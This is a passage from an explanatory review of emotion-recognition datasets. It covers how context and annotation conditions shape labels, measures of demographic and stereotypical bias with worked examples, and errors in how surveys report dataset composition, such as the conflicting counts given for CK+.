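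*Indeterminacy in Affective Computing* (Dudzik, Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues, 2025) adds a useful comparison between the conditions in which people would naturally judge emotion and the conditions that data collection imposes. For instance, people rarely stop a conversation to rate their arousal from 1 to 9. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, but creators could apply the idea with little effort by listing what they changed about the situation to record it.

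### What the annotators saw and heard

The annotator's situation needs a separate entry, because an annotator may hear only three seconds of a phone call that the customer experienced in full. Creators should state whether annotators saw only a cropped face or the entire scene, whether they heard sound, and what they knew about earlier events. Missing context may contribute to disagreement between annotators. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) found that the surrounding dialogue was unclear more often when annotators disagreed about a line's emotion.

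Giving annotators more context isn't always better. As with BAH, a model that receives only faces can't learn labels that depend on sound. Labels from annotators who see only the face will suit the model's input but may badly misrepresent what was happening. Han and Gratch's design avoids this choice by collecting face-only, situation-only and combined labels for the same videos. This triples the annotation work, so a small team might do it for a sample and publish the differences between the three sets of labels.

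The questionnaire is part of the annotator's situation too. An open question and a fixed list of basic emotions can lead to different answers, as the 2025 paper on indeterminacy points out. Annotators also vary in how much a background scene influences them, according to Rokoma.

The datasheet should state whether each label came from an observer, the recorded person or the instruction given to an actor. If a dataset has labels from more than one source, each source should have its own column.

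### EMOTIC and CAER

The EMOTIC dataset was designed to include the scene. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes its 23,571 images, which show 34,320 labelled people. Some images came from Google searches for places, activities and emotion words, and the rest from two public image collections, COCO and ADE20K.

Crowdworkers saw each photograph in full, with a red box around one person. They selected every emotion that applied from a list of 26, and rated valence, arousal and dominance (how much control the person feels) from 1 to 10. One annotator labelled each training image, about five labelled each validation image and about three labelled each test image. Agreement on the validation images averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss's kappa. More than a quarter of the people have partly hidden or very blurred faces, so annotators often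 had to rely on posture and surroundings.

Kosti and colleagues trained some neural networks on the boxed person alone and others on both the person and the whole photograph. They compared the networks by mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks people who have a given label above people who don't, up to a perfect score of 100. The best person-only model scored 23.9, and the best model with the scene scored 27.4. The scene helped most with suffering, where the score rose from 4.9 to 18.8, and sadness, where it rose from 8.1 to 19.7. The score for happiness hardly changed.

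The overall gain was 1.0 point with one training formula and 5.0 points with the other. The team found no significant difference for valence, arousal or dominance.

These results show that the scene helps a model predict the labels of annotators who also saw it. In the team's opening example, a child looks surprised in close-up, but the full photograph shows him blowing out birthday candles, which suggests that he is happy and excited. A model that associates birthday cakes with happiness would predict the annotators' label even if this child hated the party.

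To build the CAER dataset, described in *Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Networks*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2019) took 20,484 clips from 79 television shows and had three annotators label each one as neutral or one of six emotions. They kept the 13,201 clips on which at least two annotators agreed and the annotators' average confidence was high enough. Discarding over a third of the clips probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed many ambiguous expressions that a system would meet in ordinary use.

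The annotators heard the sound, but Lee and colleagues' model received only the pictures. It identified 74.1% of the emotions from the face, 77.0% from the face and scene together, and 71.9% with the face hidden. The last figure is surprisingly high, perhaps partly because the clips were split at random into training and test sets. If clips from the same show were in both sets, the model could have learned to associate particular scenery or costumes with an emotion.

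The model trained on CAER performed much worse on other material, scoring 38.7% on AFEW, a dataset of film and television clips. When trained on AFEW instead, the model scored 41.9% with the face alone and 43.1% with the scene added. A datasheet for CAER should therefore list the shows and recommend keeping each show entirely in either the training set or the test set.

### What newer models do with the scene

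Newer models start with much more information about scenes from earlier training. In *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) combined a network that processes the image of the person with CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. Their system scored 34.5 on EMOTIC, compared with 27.4 for Kosti and colleagues' system. Its scores ranged from 88.5 for engagement to 3.7 for embarrassment. All the versions they compared include the scene, so the improvement can't be attributed to the scene alone.

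Abbas and colleagues warn that a model may learn to associate hospitals with sadness, whoever is in the picture. They tried simplified versions of two methods for removing such shortcuts, and neither improved the score. But EMOTIC's annotators may have used the same shortcuts when they labelled the images. If so, removing them from the model could lower its score on EMOTIC while making it fairer to a cheerful patient. A datasheet that reports how often each emotion occurs in each type of place would help developers notice such shortcuts.

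Vision-language models can also use a written description of events. Han and Gratch gave GPT-4o mini four frames from each of their game videos. Its valence ratings correlated at 0.20 with those of annotators who knew the outcome. Adding the outcome to the model's input raised the correlation to 0.58, and then adding a score for how expressive the face was raised it to 0.68.

Outside an experiment, there may be nobody to supply the outcome. Qian and colleagues' system searches the web for it using text and frames from the video, then checks the result against parts of the scene other than the face. On videos without visible text, the system raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 17.9% to 29.8%. Additional training on the team's dataset raised it to 36.1%. These scores are far below the 72% that people achieved, although the people were given the correct event and the model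 had to find it.

A model card for such a system should include what the system searches for and where. The label for a face could change when the search results change, and searching with video frames may mean sending a person's picture to another company.

### How often datasets describe the situation

Dudzik, Jansen and colleagues surveyed how the creators of audiovisual databases had described context. They searched four digital libraries and narrowed the 1,359 records they retrieved to 84 papers introducing databases with labels for perceived emotion. From these, they selected the 18 papers on databases whose annotators had both audio and video of people interacting. For each database, they recorded which features of the situation the paper described, and they judged whether annotators could have perceived those features.

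| Feature of the situation | Papers describing it (of 18) | Annotators could perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 14 | 8 |
| Cause of the emotion | 9 | 7 |
| Language of the conversation | 8 | 7 |
| What people discussed | 4 | 1 |
| Location | 4 | 3 |
| Lighting | 2 | 2 |

These counts come from the survey's main table. The survey's text gives a lower figure for the conversation partner, whom annotators saw or heard in fewer than half of the databases that mention one. In several other cases, Dudzik and colleagues couldn't tell from the paper what annotators had perceived. Information about the annotators was even scarcer, and only just over half of the papers gave any.

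The survey also found that creators rarely varied the situation within a database. If every conversation is in Dutch, for example, a developer can't use the data to learn how expressions differ between languages, even if the datasheet records the language carefully.

The team read the papers but didn't inspect the recordings, so it may have missed context that was visible on screen. This matters less for judging documentation, because someone choosing a dataset often has only the paper to go on. The survey is now seven years old and covers only social interactions. In a bachelor's thesis, *Sender Context in Contemporary Emotion Recognition Systems and Databases*, Vasilev (2026) continued the part of the survey about the recorded people and found only four eligible datasets. None of those that reported culture included more than one culture.

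### One smile in three situations

Suppose an actor who also works in customer service makes almost the same smile, with raised cheeks and lip corners, in three recordings. The entries below are invented.

| | Posed session | Customer-service video call | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Posed: "Show me a happy face" | Spontaneous, but the employer tells staff to smile | Acted: her character smiles while hiding from a kidnapper that she has called the police |
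| Task | Hold the expression for three seconds | Explain a late refund | Perform a scripted scene |
| Place | University laboratory, even lighting | Home office, window behind her | Film set dressed as a kitchen, dim lighting |
| Other people | A researcher she had just met | An angry customer, on screen | Another actor and the film crew |
| Language and culture | English, Britain | English, between Britain and India | French, set in 1950s Paris |
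| Equipment | Fixed camera, 60 frames a second | Laptop webcam, compressed video | Cinema camera, edited shots |
| Date | March 2026 | June 2026 | Filmed in 2024 |
| What annotators had | No annotators | No annotators | The full scene, with sound and a plot summary |
| Source of label | The instruction | Her self-report, ten minutes after the call, without watching it | Majority vote of five observers |
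| Label | Happiness | Annoyance | Fear |
| Suitable use | Testing whether software detects a posed smile | Studying how staff hide annoyance | Studying how viewers understand a character |
| Unsuitable use | Estimating how often people are happy | Scoring staff on how happy they look | Inferring what the actor felt |

The film's datasheet should give both the character's age and the actor's, as AFEW does, because make-up and performance may make the actor look and sound older or younger than she is.

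All three labels are reasonable in their own datasets. But if a developer crops the faces and combines the datasets, the training data will contain three nearly identical smiles labelled happiness, annoyance and fear. A model can't learn the difference from the faces, and a developer without these entries might blame careless annotators.

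## Measuring imbalance and its effect on errors

If a datasheet gives the number of recordings in each demographic group, readers can calculate how unbalanced the dataset is. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried 17 measures of imbalance on their 20 facial-expression datasets and recommended four. Two measure representational bias, the unequal presence of demographic groups in a dataset as a whole. The other two measure stereotypical bias, an association between a demographic group and an emotion label. Many of the 17 ranked the datasets in nearly the same order, so the team mostly chose the easiest to interpret.

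### Representational bias

The first recommended measure comes from ecology, where it describes how many species a habitat effectively has. For a dataset it gives the effective number of groups,

$$\text{ENS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_g p_g \ln p_g\Big)$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the dataset that belongs to group $g$. Suppose three groups make up 81%, 13% and 6% of a dataset. Then

$$\text{ENS} = \exp(0.171 + 0.265 + 0.169) = \exp(0.605) \approx 1.83$$

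The dataset has three groups, but it is less diverse than a dataset with two groups of equal size.

The second measure, the Shannon evenness index, divides the same sum by the logarithm of the number of groups present. Here that is 0.605 / ln 3, or 0.55, where 1 means the three groups are equal in size. The index can be misleading when a group is tiny. If this dataset has 10,000 faces and its creators add one from a fourth group, the effective number stays at 1.83 but the evenness index falls to 0.44, even though the dataset has become slightly more diverse. A datasheet should therefore print the group sizes next to either measure.

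Both results also depend on the categories. If the creators merged the two smaller groups, the effective number would drop to 1.63, even though the people in the dataset would be the same. Other measures have worse problems. By the imbalance ratio, which compares the largest group with the smallest, JAFFE is perfectly balanced by gender, even though it contains ten Japanese women and no men. This happens because women are the only group, and therefore both the largest and the smallest.

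Equal groups aren't always the right target. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, propose comparing a dataset with any population the reader cares about:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |p_g - p'_g|$$

where $p'_g$ is the group's share of the other population. Suppose a company's drivers come from the same three groups in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. The dataset's similarity to these drivers is 0.89, compared with 0.52 for a perfectly equal split. In other words, 11% of the dataset would have to change groups to match the drivers. A high score doesn't mean there are enough faces from the smallest group, though. With 1,000 faces in all, that group would have only 60.

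The same formula can compare a training set with its test set, or with the people who use a system after its release. For the comparison with users, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suggest including only the most recent ones, because earlier users would hide a recent change. They estimate the shares with FairFace, but self-reported attributes would also work if both populations used the same categories.

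### Stereotypical bias

A dataset can have equal numbers of women and men and still link women with happiness. Take an invented dataset of 1,000 faces:

| | Happy | Angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Men | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The effective number of genders is 2 and the evenness index is 1, the best possible scores. Neither calculation uses the emotion labels, so the scores don't reflect that 70% of the women are labelled happy but only 50% of the men.

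Cramér's V does use the labels. It compares each cell of the table with the number expected if gender and emotion were unrelated. Since 600 of the 1,000 faces are happy, 300 of the 500 women should be happy, and 200 should be angry. The same goes for men. Every cell is therefore off by 50, and

$$\chi^2 = \frac{50^2}{300} + \frac{50^2}{200} + \frac{50^2}{300} + \frac{50^2}{200} \approx 41.7$$

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(|G|-1,\,|Y|-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{41.7/1000}{1}} \approx 0.20$$

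where $n$ is the number of faces, $|G|$ the number of groups and $|Y|$ the number of emotions. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is as strong as possible.

On the scale that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use, a value of 0.20 is a medium bias when there are two genders. The thresholds fall as the table of groups and emotions grows. With nine age bands and seven emotions, a value between 0.12 and 0.20 counts as strong, so a datasheet that describes its bias as "medium" should also give the value and the size of the table.

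V describes the whole table in one number. To find out which combination is responsible, the team recommends Ducher's Z. For a combination such as happy women, let $s$ be its share of the dataset. Let $e$ be the share expected if gender and emotion were unrelated, which is the share of women multiplied by the share of happy faces. Then

$$Z = \frac{s-e}{h-e} \ \text{ when } s \ge e, \qquad Z = \frac{s-e}{e-l} \ \text{ when } s < e$$

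where $h$ and $l$ are the highest and lowest values of $s$ that the totals for women and for happy faces allow. The highest is the smaller of those two shares, and the lowest is their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. In the invented dataset, Z for happy women is (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30), or 0.25. The dataset is thus a quarter of the way from no association to the strongest one that these totals allow, which would be a dataset where every woman is happy.

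In a real dataset, AffectNet, the imbalance appears within the emotion categories. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, ran FairFace on its training images and counted nearly equal numbers of women (142,931) and men (139,922). But women made up 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones. V, calculated from the published counts, is 0.19, close to its value in the invented example. Z is 0.18 for happy women and −0.44 for angry women, so the shortage of angry women is the more serious problem, even though the happy category has far more images.

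These figures rely on FairFace, which is fairly accurate on gender, but the choice of tool still matters. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) instead used DeepFace, on a pool of images from AffectNet, FER2013, RAF-DB and ExpW, and it classed 62% of the faces as men. AffectNet supplies about two-thirds of that pool, so both tools could be right only if roughly nine in ten faces in the other three datasets were men.

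### Laboratory datasets and web datasets

The two biases tend to occur in different datasets. Among the 20 datasets, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found the most representational bias in those recorded in laboratories, some of which show only one racial group. Most laboratory datasets had almost no stereotypical bias, because every participant performed every emotion. The exceptions, such as CK+ and GEMEP, recorded only some emotions from each person.

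The most diverse datasets, ExpW, RAF-DB and MMAFEDB, were collected through web searches. Each had an effective number of at least 5.7 out of nine age bands and 3.6 out of seven racial groups. But most web datasets had a weak or medium association between emotion and gender, age or race. Even ExpW, which the team recommends as the least biased web dataset overall, had far too few people in their fifties labelled as afraid and too few East Asian people labelled as angry.

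Having too few people from a group and having a skewed mix of emotions within that group are separate biases, and a developer can't fix one by correcting the other. Adding more older people to a dataset makes it more representative, but if most of the new faces are sad, a model trained on it also learns to associate age with sadness.

### Whether imbalance leads to unequal errors

The same team tested this by training a neural network, ResNet50, on altered versions of AffectNet with about 117,000 images each. They measured recall, the share of faces with a given label that the model identifies correctly. In one series they changed the proportion of women in every emotion at once. Even with no women in the training data, the model did only slightly worse on women for most emotions. The largest effect was on anger, where recall for women was about 20% higher with only women in the training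 data than with none.

In another series, the proportion of women varied only among happy faces and stayed at half in every other category. With no happy women in the training data, the model identified fewer than 40% of the happy women in the test. Once women made up more than a tenth of the happy faces, it identified over 85%.

The second dataset had more women and an effective number of genders of 1.79 instead of 1. It was much better by that measure but produced the worse result. A likely reason is that a model trained only on men cannot learn a difference between men and women, and a smile looks much the same on both. A model trained on thousands of sad, neutral and angry women but no happy ones can learn to treat a woman's face as evidence against happiness.

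Anger recognition was more sensitive to gender imbalance than happiness recognition. With a balanced dataset, the model identified about 40% of angry faces of either gender. For women, this rose to about 60% when all the angry training faces were women and fell to about 10% when none were, changing fairly steadily in between. AffectNet's gender imbalance therefore probably harms recall for angry faces, 28% of which are women, but not for happy faces, 60% of which are women.

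"Biased Heritage" extended these experiments to race and to more measures of unequal performance. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues designed 66 versions of AffectNet, drew three random samples for each, and trained a ResNet50 on each of the 198 resulting datasets. For each attribute, every version had the same number of images and the same mix of emotions, so only the demographics changed. One experiment varied a group's share of the whole dataset, another varied its share of the happy faces, and a third varied its shares of the angry and sad faces in opposite directions.

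The team then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if more imbalance in the data always goes with more inequality in the model. Cramér's V had correlations between 0.53 and 0.70 with all seven measures of unequal performance. For the measures of representational bias, the correlations were all between −0.15 and 0.15.

The contrast is partly a result of the design, because two of the three experiments varied stereotypical bias. In the experiment on overall shares alone, one measure of unequal recall had a correlation of 0.83 with representational bias. So representational bias also made recall less equal, but by less than stereotypical bias did. This fits the earlier finding that removing women altogether made little difference.

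V also gives little weight to rare emotions. It was higher when the team altered only happy faces than when they altered angry and sad faces together, even though the second change generally made the models more unequal. Happy faces are nearly half of AffectNet, so changing their composition affects V much more than changing the small anger and sadness categories. A reader should check Z for the rarer emotions before concluding from a low V that a dataset is safe.

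Biased data made the models less accurate as well as less equal, with errors rising by up to 5% in the most extreme cases. The team argues that correcting a dataset could improve both. However, some versions had a V above 0.5, far more than AffectNet's own 0.19, so the gains from correcting an ordinary dataset would probably be smaller. All the results also came from one dataset and one type of network.

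### Unequal results from balanced data

The models in "Biased Heritage" performed differently across groups even at the starting point, where the training data was balanced. The differences were larger for race than for gender.

Some of that gap may be chance. The test set has 3,488 images, about 500 per emotion, and FairFace classed 68% of AffectNet's training faces as White, so the other racial groups may have only a few dozen test faces for each emotion. The team's own measures also use the largest difference between any two groups, which tends to grow with the number of groups. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of correctly identifying a sad face from any group, and the test has 25 sad faces from each. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 11 percentage points between two groups, and about 23 points between the best and worst of five.

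There are also reasons to expect real differences. Balancing the number of happy women and happy men doesn't correct the labels. Chen and Joo found that AffectNet's annotators called smiling women happy more often than smiling men. The test labels came from the same process, so a model could score well by reproducing the annotators' habit. Equal numbers also don't ensure that the images of women and men are equally good or their expressions equally clear.

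The choice of model matters too. Hosseini and colleagues trained or fine-tuned seven models on the same pool of 404,755 images from four datasets. Their pool wasn't balanced, but since it was identical for every model, it can't explain why some models were more unequal than others. They combined four fairness measures into a bias score, where 0 means no difference between groups. The four models that they trained in full had these results:

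| Model | Average accuracy across emotions | Racial gap in recall, worst emotion | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 54.7% | 21.3 points | 14.6 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 19.2 points | 15.3 |
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 20.5 points | 15.6 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 25.2 points | 19.0 |

ViT was the most accurate of the four models and the most unequal, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the model with the largest gaps. But accuracy and inequality don't always rise together. POSTER, a specialised model that the team only fine-tuned, reached 62.4% accuracy with a bias score of 15.5.

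The exact ranking is less certain because the scores have no confidence intervals and one of the four measures, the ratio of missed faces to false alarms, produces much larger numbers than the others. Without that measure, CLIP would replace ViT as the most unequal of the seven models, and the scores would range only from 10.7 to 12.8.

Hosseini and colleagues also scored the datasets, from 27.9 for FER2013 to 30.4 for AffectNet, with higher scores meaning more bias. These scores deserve less trust. One component measures how much knowing a person's gender helps predict their emotion label. The paper's formula gives about 2% when applied to the team's own table of gender and expression for the pooled data, but the published values for the four datasets range from 26% to 33%. The team probably didn't calculate this component as the paper describes.

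In another experiment, they trained a model to guess which dataset a face came from, and it guessed well for three of the four. It probably relied on differences in resolution, cropping and lighting. A model can learn to depend on such features, and a buyer could not tell this from a table of ages and genders.

### Age and undetected faces

Hosseini and colleagues found smaller gaps for age than for gender or race. But 98.6% of their images showed people with DeepFace age estimates between 16 and 53, and they required at least 1,000 images per group, so children and older people may have been left out of the comparison entirely. An earlier study that included more older people reached the opposite conclusion.

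*Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) examines nine datasets labelled with facial action units, most of which gave only totals or ranges for the people recorded. Four coders watched the recordings and estimated each person's age, gender and ethnicity where the datasets' creators hadn't reported it. About 71% of the frames showed people between 20 and 30.

The team then tested two existing models. Their main measure was F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with both misses and false alarms. These are the results for NISL2020, with each age band's share of the data its developers had used to train it on action units:

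| Age | Share of training frames | People tested | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–14 | 3.8% | 13 | 0.723 |
| 15–24 | 42.8% | 166 | 0.617 |
| 25–34 | 45.8% | 219 | 0.600 |
| 35–44 | 2.4% | 23 | 0.572 |
| 45–54 | 2.7% | 9 | 0.296 |
| 55–64 | 0.1% | 9 | 0.224 |
| 65–74 | 2.3% | 5 | 0.357 |
| 75–84 | None | 1 | 0.218 |

Performance falls sharply after age 44, but the table doesn't support attributing the drop simply to the shortage of older people in the training data. The model did almost as well on people aged 35 to 44 as on people ten years younger, even though the 35 to 44 group was just as scarce as the 45 to 54 group. Children were also scarce, and the model performed best on them.

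Pahl and colleagues attribute the children's result to the unusually good images and labels in ERIK, the dataset that all 13 children came from. Low-quality data may explain the older people's result, because many of them came from UNBC, a dataset of poor videos of people with shoulder pain, on which the model scored only 0.271 overall. F1 also depends on how common a facial movement is, so it can differ between groups whose error rates are the same. The second model, OpenFace, also did worse on older people in a test that didn't include UNBC, but only four people in that test were over 44. The evidence suggests an age problem but is much too limited to show how large it is.

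NISL2020 analyses only the faces that a separate program finds, and that program found 48.8% of the African-American faces and 95.1% of all others. Most of the failures came from one dataset with soft lighting and a dark blue background. In another dataset, which had a bright background, the program found 85.8% of African-American faces.

On detected faces alone, NISL2020 scores 0.541 for African-American people and 0.640 for Asian people, the highest-scoring group with more than one person. When Pahl and colleagues counted every undetected face as an error, the scores fell to 0.184 and 0.621. The composition of NISL2020's training data couldn't have revealed this, because the fault was in the face detector, a separate program with its own training data.

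### What a composition table can replace

With a table of group sizes by emotion, a buyer can calculate all four recommended measures without obtaining the images or running a classifier on them. The buyer can also reject a dataset that has no children before paying to test a reading tutor on it. A developer can see that angry women are scarce in the dataset and collect more images of them before training a model.

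Group totals don't show whether emotion labels are spread evenly across groups. In the invented dataset of 120 people in England, the four age bands have an effective number of 3.7, close to the ideal of 4. But the table doesn't show how many clips in each band have each emotion label, so readers can't calculate Cramér's V, which measures how strongly age band and emotion label are associated. For two genders and seven emotions, creators would need to add only 14 clip counts.

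A table of the dataset's composition cannot replace error rates for each group, because those rates depend on the model, the labels and every other program in the system. Measuring them requires a disaggregated test, which should run on the complete system and count undetected faces as failures.

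## What published datasets and model cards report

Many dataset creators don't publish group sizes at all, so a buyer usually won't find a table of group sizes by emotion. Saakyan and colleagues read the publications behind 130 datasets of faces and voices released between 1996 and 2020, and noted whether each publication gave the gender, age and ethnicity of the recorded people and of the annotators.

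### The people recorded and the annotators

Saakyan and colleagues took dataset names from review articles and research abstracts. A program searched the abstracts for capitalised abbreviations in brackets, and the team dropped any name that appeared fewer than four times. Obscure datasets were therefore less likely to be counted, and their documentation may well be worse than that of better-known datasets.

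| Information published | For recorded people | For annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94 of 130 (72%) | 18 of 130 (14%) |
| Age range | 49 of 130 (38%) | 9 of 130 (7%) |
| Anything about ethnicity | 53 of 130 (41%) | 13 of 130 (10%) |

The annotator column is slightly unfair, because a dataset of acted speech may take its labels from the script and have no annotators. The team confirmed that 54 datasets used outside annotators. Even if all the information about annotators came from those 54, only a third of them reported the annotators' gender, a quarter their ethnicity and a sixth their age. For another 69, the team found no information on whether outsiders or the recorded people had rated the recordings.

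Dataset creators reported gender more often than any other attribute, and it was also the most balanced, with about as many men as women in the typical dataset. Ethnicity was much less balanced. White people made up 81% of participants on average in the datasets that included them and gave percentages. Black and Latino people appeared in only eight datasets and were always a minority.

These averages cover only the datasets whose creators disclosed ethnicity. A team that recruited widely has more reason to publish a breakdown than a team that recorded its own students, so the other datasets may be even less diverse.

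Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga audited 26 datasets released between 1998 and 2018. They left out web-collected datasets, so researchers had met every participant and should have found it easy to record demographic details. Yet 14 of the 26 datasets have no entry for race in the audit's main table.

Ten of the 11 face datasets have an entry for race, but only two of the 15 datasets of voices, bodies, physiological signals or combinations of these do. This may be because researchers who work with cameras are more used to thinking about appearance. The language and culture of the people in a voice dataset are also worth recording.

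Seven of the 26 papers gave no information about participants' ages. In all but one of the papers that gave an average age, it was between 20 and 30, probably because many research groups record their own students. Only five papers mentioned health or personality criteria for taking part. Readers of the others can't tell whether the researchers accepted everyone or excluded people without reporting it.

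### Newer surveys

Both audits are now several years old. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 face datasets published between 1997 and 2022 and gives an age range for 19 of them (68%), compared with 38% in the earlier audit. The higher figure may partly reflect how the team chose datasets. They deliberately looked for datasets of children and older adults, and the creators of such datasets have an obvious reason to report age.

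Age reporting in the list has not improved over time. The list gives an age range for 14 of the 18 datasets published before 2017, but for only five of the ten published since. These numbers are small, and the drop is probably because more of the recent datasets come from the web.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested 24 datasets, of which only nine had ethnicity labels. RAF-DB was one of those without them, although its creators recorded race, age range and gender, according to *Affective Computing Databases* (Vaz, Rodrigues and Cardoso, 2024). Gaya-Morey and colleagues couldn't get access to the original, so they used a public copy with about half the images. That copy probably lacks the labels, much as the TensorFlow copy of CREMA-D lacks the actors' ages.

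The same study suggests why developers use datasets despite poor documentation. The team trained two neural networks on each dataset and tested them on all the others. Networks trained on AffectNet did best, with an average F1 of 0.61, followed by those trained on FER2013, at 0.50. The top five datasets all came from the web, and none had ethnicity labels. The nine datasets that did have them averaged 0.36. Networks trained on RaFD, a laboratory dataset, scored 0.98 on other RaFD images and 0.45 on other datasets.

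Web datasets probably work well as training data because they are large and varied. But a developer who selects training data by performance will tend to choose the datasets with the least information about the people in them.

In a 2026 thesis, Vasilev found seven recognition systems that used details such as a speaker's personality, gender or culture to improve their predictions. None of the seven teams checked whether its system worked equally well for different groups, though all had at least some of the information needed for such a disaggregated evaluation. The sample is tiny, and an AI model did the first round of screening. The thesis also can't show how often information about the recorded people is missing, because papers were eligible only if they used such information.

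### Why CK+ has both 210 people and 123

CK+ is one of the most widely used laboratory datasets of facial expressions. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga say it includes 210 people, while Gaya-Morey and colleagues say 123. Both numbers appear on the same page of the paper that introduced the dataset.

*The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) reports the demographics of the 210 adults who were recorded. They were 18 to 50 years old, 69% were female, 81% were Euro-American, 13% were Afro-American and 6% belonged to other groups. The CK+ release contains 593 image sequences from 123 people, but the paper gives no separate age, gender or ethnicity figures for them.

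The percentages come from *Comprehensive Database for Facial Expression Analysis* (Kanade, Cohn and Tian, 2000), which described the original recordings ten years before CK+. By then the team had digitised sequences from 182 of the 210 people. The first public release, known as CK, was even smaller.

| Stage | People | Published description of these people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 210 | Aged 18–50; 69% female; 81% Euro-American, 13% Afro-American, 6% other |
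| Digitised by 2000 | 182 | None |
| First release (CK) | 97 | Aged 18–30; 65% female; 15% African-American, 3% Asian or Latino |
| Second release (CK+) | 123 | None |
| CK+ sequences suitable for testing emotion recognition | 118 | None |

The description of the first release comes from the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's web page *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database*. The page lists 100 people and about 500 sequences, while Lucey and colleagues report 97 and 486, so it presumably describes the same release in round numbers.

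If the web page is right, the usual description of people in CK+ as aged 18 to 50 is misleading. Lucey and colleagues added 26 people to the first release. Even if all 26 were over 30, 97 of the 123 people in CK+ would be 30 or younger, whereas a developer who read "18 to 50" might reasonably expect a good number of people in their forties. The share of women could be from 51% to 72%, depending on how many of the 26 were women.

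Later researchers have attached the old percentages to the new total. *Training and Profiling a Pediatric Emotion Recognition Classifier on Mobile Devices* (Banerjee, Washington and colleagues, 2021) lists CK+ as 123 people, 69% of them female and 81% "Caucasian". Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the problem, because 85 out of 123 is also 69% and 100 out of 123 is also 81%. The original term "Euro-American" has also become "Caucasian".

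The percentages might be roughly right for the 123 people, but part of a dataset can differ greatly from the whole, as one part of CK+ does. The researchers also recorded some people smiling at the experimenter between posing tasks. Lucey and colleagues selected 122 of these unposed smiles, from 66 people, for a separate part of the dataset. Of the 66, 91% were female, compared with 69% of everyone recorded.

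Gaya-Morey and colleagues give the age range of CK+ as 18 to 50 in a table, but their text says the dataset includes a small proportion of children. They used software to estimate ages when a dataset didn't supply them, and the software probably mistook some young adults for children. Someone who read only the text might include CK+ in a training set for a children's product.

Lucey and colleagues were much more careful about the emotion labels than about the composition of the release. They warned that the labels people had been using with the first release "refer to what was requested rather than what was actually performed". For CK+, they compared the action units in each sequence with published rules for each emotion, then checked by eye whether the expression looked right. Only 327 of the 593 sequences passed. The paper lists the main criteria, such as the requirement that a "happy"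 face have raised lip corners, and the number of sequences for each emotion, from 18 for contempt to 83 for surprise.

### Errors in other published counts

The problem extends beyond CK+. Vaz and colleagues compared how ten survey articles, published between 2020 and early 2024, described 111 emotion datasets. The surveys mentioned these datasets 191 times in all. Based on their reported percentages, about 28% of the mentions cited the wrong original paper, 49% had a wrong or missing publication year, and 86% had no working link to the data. The surveys also often omitted the number of people or recordings.

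These are faults in the surveys, and the original papers may contain the missing details. But a developer choosing a dataset often starts with a survey and may never open the original paper if the survey rules the dataset out.

The table below includes some of the conflicts Vaz and colleagues found, and others from comparing Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga's audit with Gaya-Morey and colleagues' list.

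| Dataset | Published counts | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 210 or 123 people | Everyone recorded, or everyone in the release |
| MMI | 25 or 75 people | An addition to the dataset, or the whole dataset |
| BU-4DFE | 41 or 101 people | The lower count belongs to another dataset |
| SAVEE | 14 or 4 people | A mistake in a survey; the creators recorded four |
| GEMEP-FERA | 7,000 or 289 recordings | The full GEMEP collection, or the part used for a competition |

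For MMI, Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga cite a 2010 paper whose recordings were, according to its title, an addition to the dataset. Gaya-Morey and colleagues give the right total in their table, but the breakdown in their text (10 Europeans, 3 South Americans and 12 Asians) covers only 25 people, a third of the participants. They applied figures for a small group to a larger one, the reverse of what researchers did with CK+.

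Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga's entry for BU-4DFE looks like a copying mistake. Their table lists 41 people, 56.1% of them female, for both BU-4DFE and BP4D-Spontaneous, a different dataset from the same family, whereas Gaya-Morey and colleagues' ethnic breakdown for BU-4DFE adds up to 101 people.

Such errors can affect a survey's conclusions. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga count 210 people from CK+ among the 1,121 in their audit, or 19%. If they had used the number of people in the released dataset, the share would be about 12%. The correction would not change their main findings, since few datasets had older participants either way, but it would change any total that pools people across datasets.

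Vaz and colleagues propose a minimum record to prevent these problems. Whoever publishes or reviews a dataset would describe nine things:

1. the type of data, such as video or heart rate
2. the number of recordings and people, and their age, gender and ethnicity
3. the emotion labels, the number of annotators and how well they agreed
4. the source of the data and how it was collected
5. consent and privacy
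6. technical quality, such as resolution and frame rate
7. how to get access
8. known limitations and biases
9. the version and any changes

The list is shorter than the 50 questions in a datasheet, so survey authors might use it. Its third item doesn't ask who the annotators were, which is a serious gap for emotion data. The list also might not have caught the CK+ error. Vaz and colleagues themselves describe CK+ as showing 123 people aged 18 to 50. A better record would put the version number next to every count, and its age, gender and ethnicity figures would have to add up to the number of people in that version.

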